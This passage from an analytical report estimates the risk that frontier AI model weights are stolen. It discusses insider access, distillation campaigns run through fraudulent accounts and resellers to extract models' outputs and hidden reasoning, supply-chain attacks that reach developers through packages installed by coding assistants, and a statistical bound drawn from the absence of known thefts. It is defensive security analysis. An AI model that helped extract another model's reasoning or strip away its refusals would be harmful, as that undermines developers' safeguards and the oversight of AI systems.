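There is no known public figure for how many people at any frontier developer can copy its weights. Among employees with access, the rates worked out earlier ranged from one China-linked theft a year per 500,000 people to one per 1,000. If 200 people could copy a developer's weights, those rates would give a yearly chance of theft between 0.04 and 18 per cent, a range too wide to be reassuring. The rates also come mostly from engineers who wanted a new job, so they may understate the risk from a spy service that learned the 200 names and concentrated on them. Xu's office, by contrast, had to spend years inviting engineers to give talks before it found useful ones.

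People other than employees might also reach the file. Developers also sell access to their models through outside cloud companies, whose machines may have to hold the weights. The Cloud Hopper hackers got into their victims' networks through similar outside companies.

Stolen weights resemble the turbine software in the Sinovel case more than a recipe for memory chips. Using them still takes some tacit knowledge, but much less than running a chip factory. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected Chinese hackers have installed and run an open-weight model on cloud computers they had broken into. But an open-weight model is an easy case, because its developer wants other people to run it. A stolen model might need the developer's own software, and Google's models run on chips that Google designed. A thief might therefore also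 want some of the secrets that Ding took, or an engineer who had worked with the model.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, but serving millions of customers still takes many advanced chips. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese companies lacked the AI chips to compete directly with American developers. This shortage would limit a company that wanted to sell a stolen model, but it would matter less to an intelligence service that wanted one for a few hundred hackers, particularly if the hackers ran it on their victims' computers.

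Weights lose their value quickly. Mahmood cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If so, stolen weights would save a Chinese developer about seven months. In the nine cases compared earlier, the median time to discovery was up to 16 months, so a theft might be discovered only after the model had lost most of its value. By contrast, South Korean authorities still say the Samsung recipe that CXMT obtained in 2016 helped China's later progress in memory chips.

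The seven-month figure is an average, and the gap could be longer for a particular ability that matters to an army or a spy service. The figure also reflects whatever Chinese companies have already gained from distillation and any unnoticed thefts, so it doesn't show how far behind they would be without them. A thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal each new model, so a hacker with lasting access would be more useful than an engineer who copies files once and resigns.

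Most of the features that make weights harder to steal work best against a lone engineer. A state with hackers, money and time can get round them more easily. The insider cases therefore probably overstate the risk that a departing engineer will take the weights, and a theft of weights is more likely to involve a state than the typical theft in the court records is.

### What Chinese companies have taken

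American developers and officials mainly accuse Chinese AI companies of distillation, which uses a model's answers without taking its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

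The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skill. It traced some of the traffic to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The attribution comes from the alleged victim, and no court has tested it. But it is unusually specific, because the companies had to send every request through systems that Anthropic or its partners could observe.

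The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

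According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies used "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI. They also say DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

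Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025, and several other models released after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates as printed can't all be right. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic had made separately and in more detail, but they are a reason not to treat everything in the advisory as established.

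The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That claim is weaker than saying the government ordered or paid for the campaigns, and the agencies published no evidence for it. It resembles the allegation in the Micron case that the buyer, Fujian Jinhua, knew about the theft, which prosecutors could not prove.

China's embassy in Washington called the American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. CNN reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology. Neither reply, as reported, addressed the fraudulent accounts or the resellers. The timing gave China some grounds for suspicion. Rozen and Vicens noted for Reuters that the April accusation came shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing, and the September advisory shortly before President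 Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is a standard technique, and the developers who complain about it also use it. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Companies outside China also distil their rivals' models. According to Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted using its models' output to train models at his company xAI.

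The case for calling distillation theft rests on how the companies got the output. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes unauthorized distillation as intellectual-property theft and a breach of Google's terms of service, but says the method has legitimate uses. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that used it there had to disguise itself. Anthropic can fairly complain about that, although most people wouldn't call the disguise theft.

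Trade-secret law fits the complaint badly. A trade secret must be secret, and the answers that a developer sells to millions of customers are not. Federal law also lets a competitor study a product to work out how it was made, but it treats misrepresentation, which includes using a fraudulent account, as an improper way to get a secret. The best candidate for a real secret is the reasoning a model does before it answers, which some developers do not show to customers in full. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces and that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

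Officials have been somewhat careful in how they describe distillation. In the summary of their advisory, the three agencies describe "malicious" extraction that breaks the developers' terms of use. The phrase "trade secrets" comes from CNN's report on the advisory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not. No American prosecutor is known to have charged anyone with trade-secret theft for distilling a model.

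Whether distillation is called theft matters less for policy than for counting cases. The main argument for government action in an analysis for Just Security, a law and policy journal, is that it would keep the extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, and that argument does not depend on a finding of theft. Reuters had already reported in July that Chinese military researchers were using the output of leading American models to train Chinese ones. But counting the distillation campaigns as thefts would fill the reference class with successes, none of which involved getting past the protections around a model's weights, so they should be counted separately.

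### Does distillation make the theft of weights less likely?

A Chinese company has less reason to steal a model if it can get much of the model's ability by asking it questions, which is called distillation. Distillation needs no hacker or insider, and the staff who do it can stay in China. Stolen weights go out of date when the developer releases a better model, but a company using distillation can switch to the new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

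On the other hand, the campaigns show that the companies want the capabilities of American models and will break rules to get them. The copies also fall short of the originals. Kratsios said only that they "appear" to match American models, and Anthropic describes the model trained this way as the less capable of the two. Stolen weights would be a better source of training data for a company that already distils, because it could generate as much as its chips allowed, including the hidden reasoning, without paying for accounts or worrying about a ban.

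Defences against distillation could also push companies towards theft. The agencies advise developers to check customers' identities more strictly, limit how much reasoning a suspect sees and switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If these measures work, distillation will become a less useful way to get American capabilities cheaply, but companies will still want them.

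The first argument is stronger for now, at least for companies. Using false accounts is common in rough business rivalry, and is weak evidence that a company would hire hackers or bribe an engineer. The argument is much less reassuring about the Ministry of State Security, which may want a model for purposes distillation can't serve, such as running it without the developer watching or removing its refusals to help with attacks. The companies that distil may not be the ones that would steal the weights, so their behaviour is little evidence of the ministry's plans.

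### Hackers who look for AI models

According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, Google's threat researchers did not see state hacking groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products in late 2025, but they did see private companies and researchers frequently attempt distillation.

By September 2026 Google was reporting more interest in AI research and models from both spies and criminals. It described a Chinese state group, UNC6508, that targets proprietary AI research at universities, medical institutions and military research bodies in North America, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The victims it described do not include the frontier developers. The group's activity is good evidence that Chinese state hackers want AI secrets, and they may choose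 targets with weaker defences. They may also have attacked developers without Google noticing, since Google sees only part of what happens on other companies' networks.

Criminals have already stolen AI models. In the second quarter of 2026, extortion gangs took models, prompts and source code from organizations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. One victim, a healthcare organization, lost drug research and its own AI model, according to SecurityBrief US. A healthcare organization's own model is likely to be much smaller and less closely guarded than a frontier model, so the theft is weak evidence of how hard a frontier model would be to steal.

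It does show that someone other than a state can have a motive to steal weights. If a gang published a frontier model's weights, Chinese companies and spies could get them along with everyone else, even if no one in China had asked for them. A forecast limited to thefts by China would leave out this possibility.

The same researchers warned about a route into developers' networks that hardly appears in the court cases. A criminal group tampered with shared software packages that programmers and AI coding assistants install automatically, then collected passwords for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. AI developers rely heavily on such packages and assistants. An attacker who got in this way would not need to recruit an insider, so the usual warning signs of insider theft, such as an abrupt resignation, would be absent.

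### The recorder at OpenAI

The most recent insider case at a frontier developer has no known link to China. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

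OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for about two days. Investigators say Alfozan had searched the company's systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, and that on 5 October he went into the room and looked around the television. Security staff then found a second recorder in a bag that also held his identification, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

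Prosecutors have not alleged in any charge that he worked for a foreign state. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, but not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage. In a filing that month, however, prosecutors said he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

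By late November the suggestion of espionage had weakened. Prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Tse remarked, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Having such material doesn't prove he stole it, but prosecutors could still add charges. His trial is due to start on 20 January, though his lawyers want a delay.

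Like the engineers in the Apple cases, he had an offer in his home country, allegedly collected material in secret and was about to fly there. But he allegedly collected recordings of conversations, which can contain plans and research ideas but not weights. Prosecutors said that they were made throughout September and included some about OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). If that is right, the recording had gone on for weeks before staff found the device in the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026).

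Whether the recordings would have gone to Riyadh or Beijing makes no difference to a developer's head of security. Saudi recruitment in Silicon Valley has a precedent. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. A developer that prepared only for China-linked thefts would overlook almost two-thirds of Fang and Li's cases, and screening for Chinese nationality would not have flagged Alfozan.

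### What a clean record can show

Alper wrote in the autumn of 2026 that few thefts of model weights by hostile actors were publicly known. None of the accusations described above involves a Chinese actor taking a frontier developer's weights. If there has been no such theft, that limits how high the risk can plausibly have been.

Four frontier developers over four years make 16 developer-years. If each developer had a chance *p* of losing its weights to China in any one year, the chance of 16 developer-years without a theft would be (1 − *p*)^16. A common convention is to rule out any *p* that would give the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^16 = 0.05 puts the upper limit on *p* at about 17 per cent.

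Statisticians often use the rule of three to bound the probability of an event that has not yet happened. After *n* trials without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 16 developer-years the bound is 3/16, or about 19 per cent a year. If each of the four developers faced that risk, the chance that at least one would lose its weights in a given year would be more than half.

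Much lower rates also fit the record. If the true rate were 5 per cent a year, the earlier rough estimate for insider theft at a company that is an obvious target, there would be a 44 per cent chance of 16 years without a known theft. At 10 per cent a year the chance would be 19 per cent, and at 30 per cent it would be about 1 in 300. The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that China steals weights from most developers every few years and leaves traces that become public. We can't use it to tell an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

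The calculation also assumes that any theft would have become public. If only half of thefts would have, the bound doubles to 38 per cent. If only one in five would have, it is 94 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Delays in disclosure also raise the bound. Hewlett Packard found its intruders in 2012, but the Cloud Hopper campaign did not become public until 2017. If a theft of weights took two years to become public, the last two years of every developer's record would provide no evidence. That would leave eight developer-years and a bound of 38 per cent, even if every theft eventually became public.

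A single confirmed theft in 16 developer-years would also raise the upper limit, though not dramatically, to about 30 per cent a year (4.7/16). News of such a theft would probably raise people's fears much more than it would raise the estimate, because the clean record never justified much confidence.

The developer-years are not equally informative either. Model weights were worth less to a thief in 2023 than they are now, and Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them. The four developers are also not independent trials, since one hacking group may attack all of them with the same tools. The record is therefore weaker evidence about the next few years than a count of 16 developer-years suggests.

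Developers could improve the estimate by sharing what they know about failed attempts. Sixteen developer-years would be far more worrying if security staff had blocked 30 serious attempts to copy weights in that time than if nobody had tried, but outsiders can't tell which happened.
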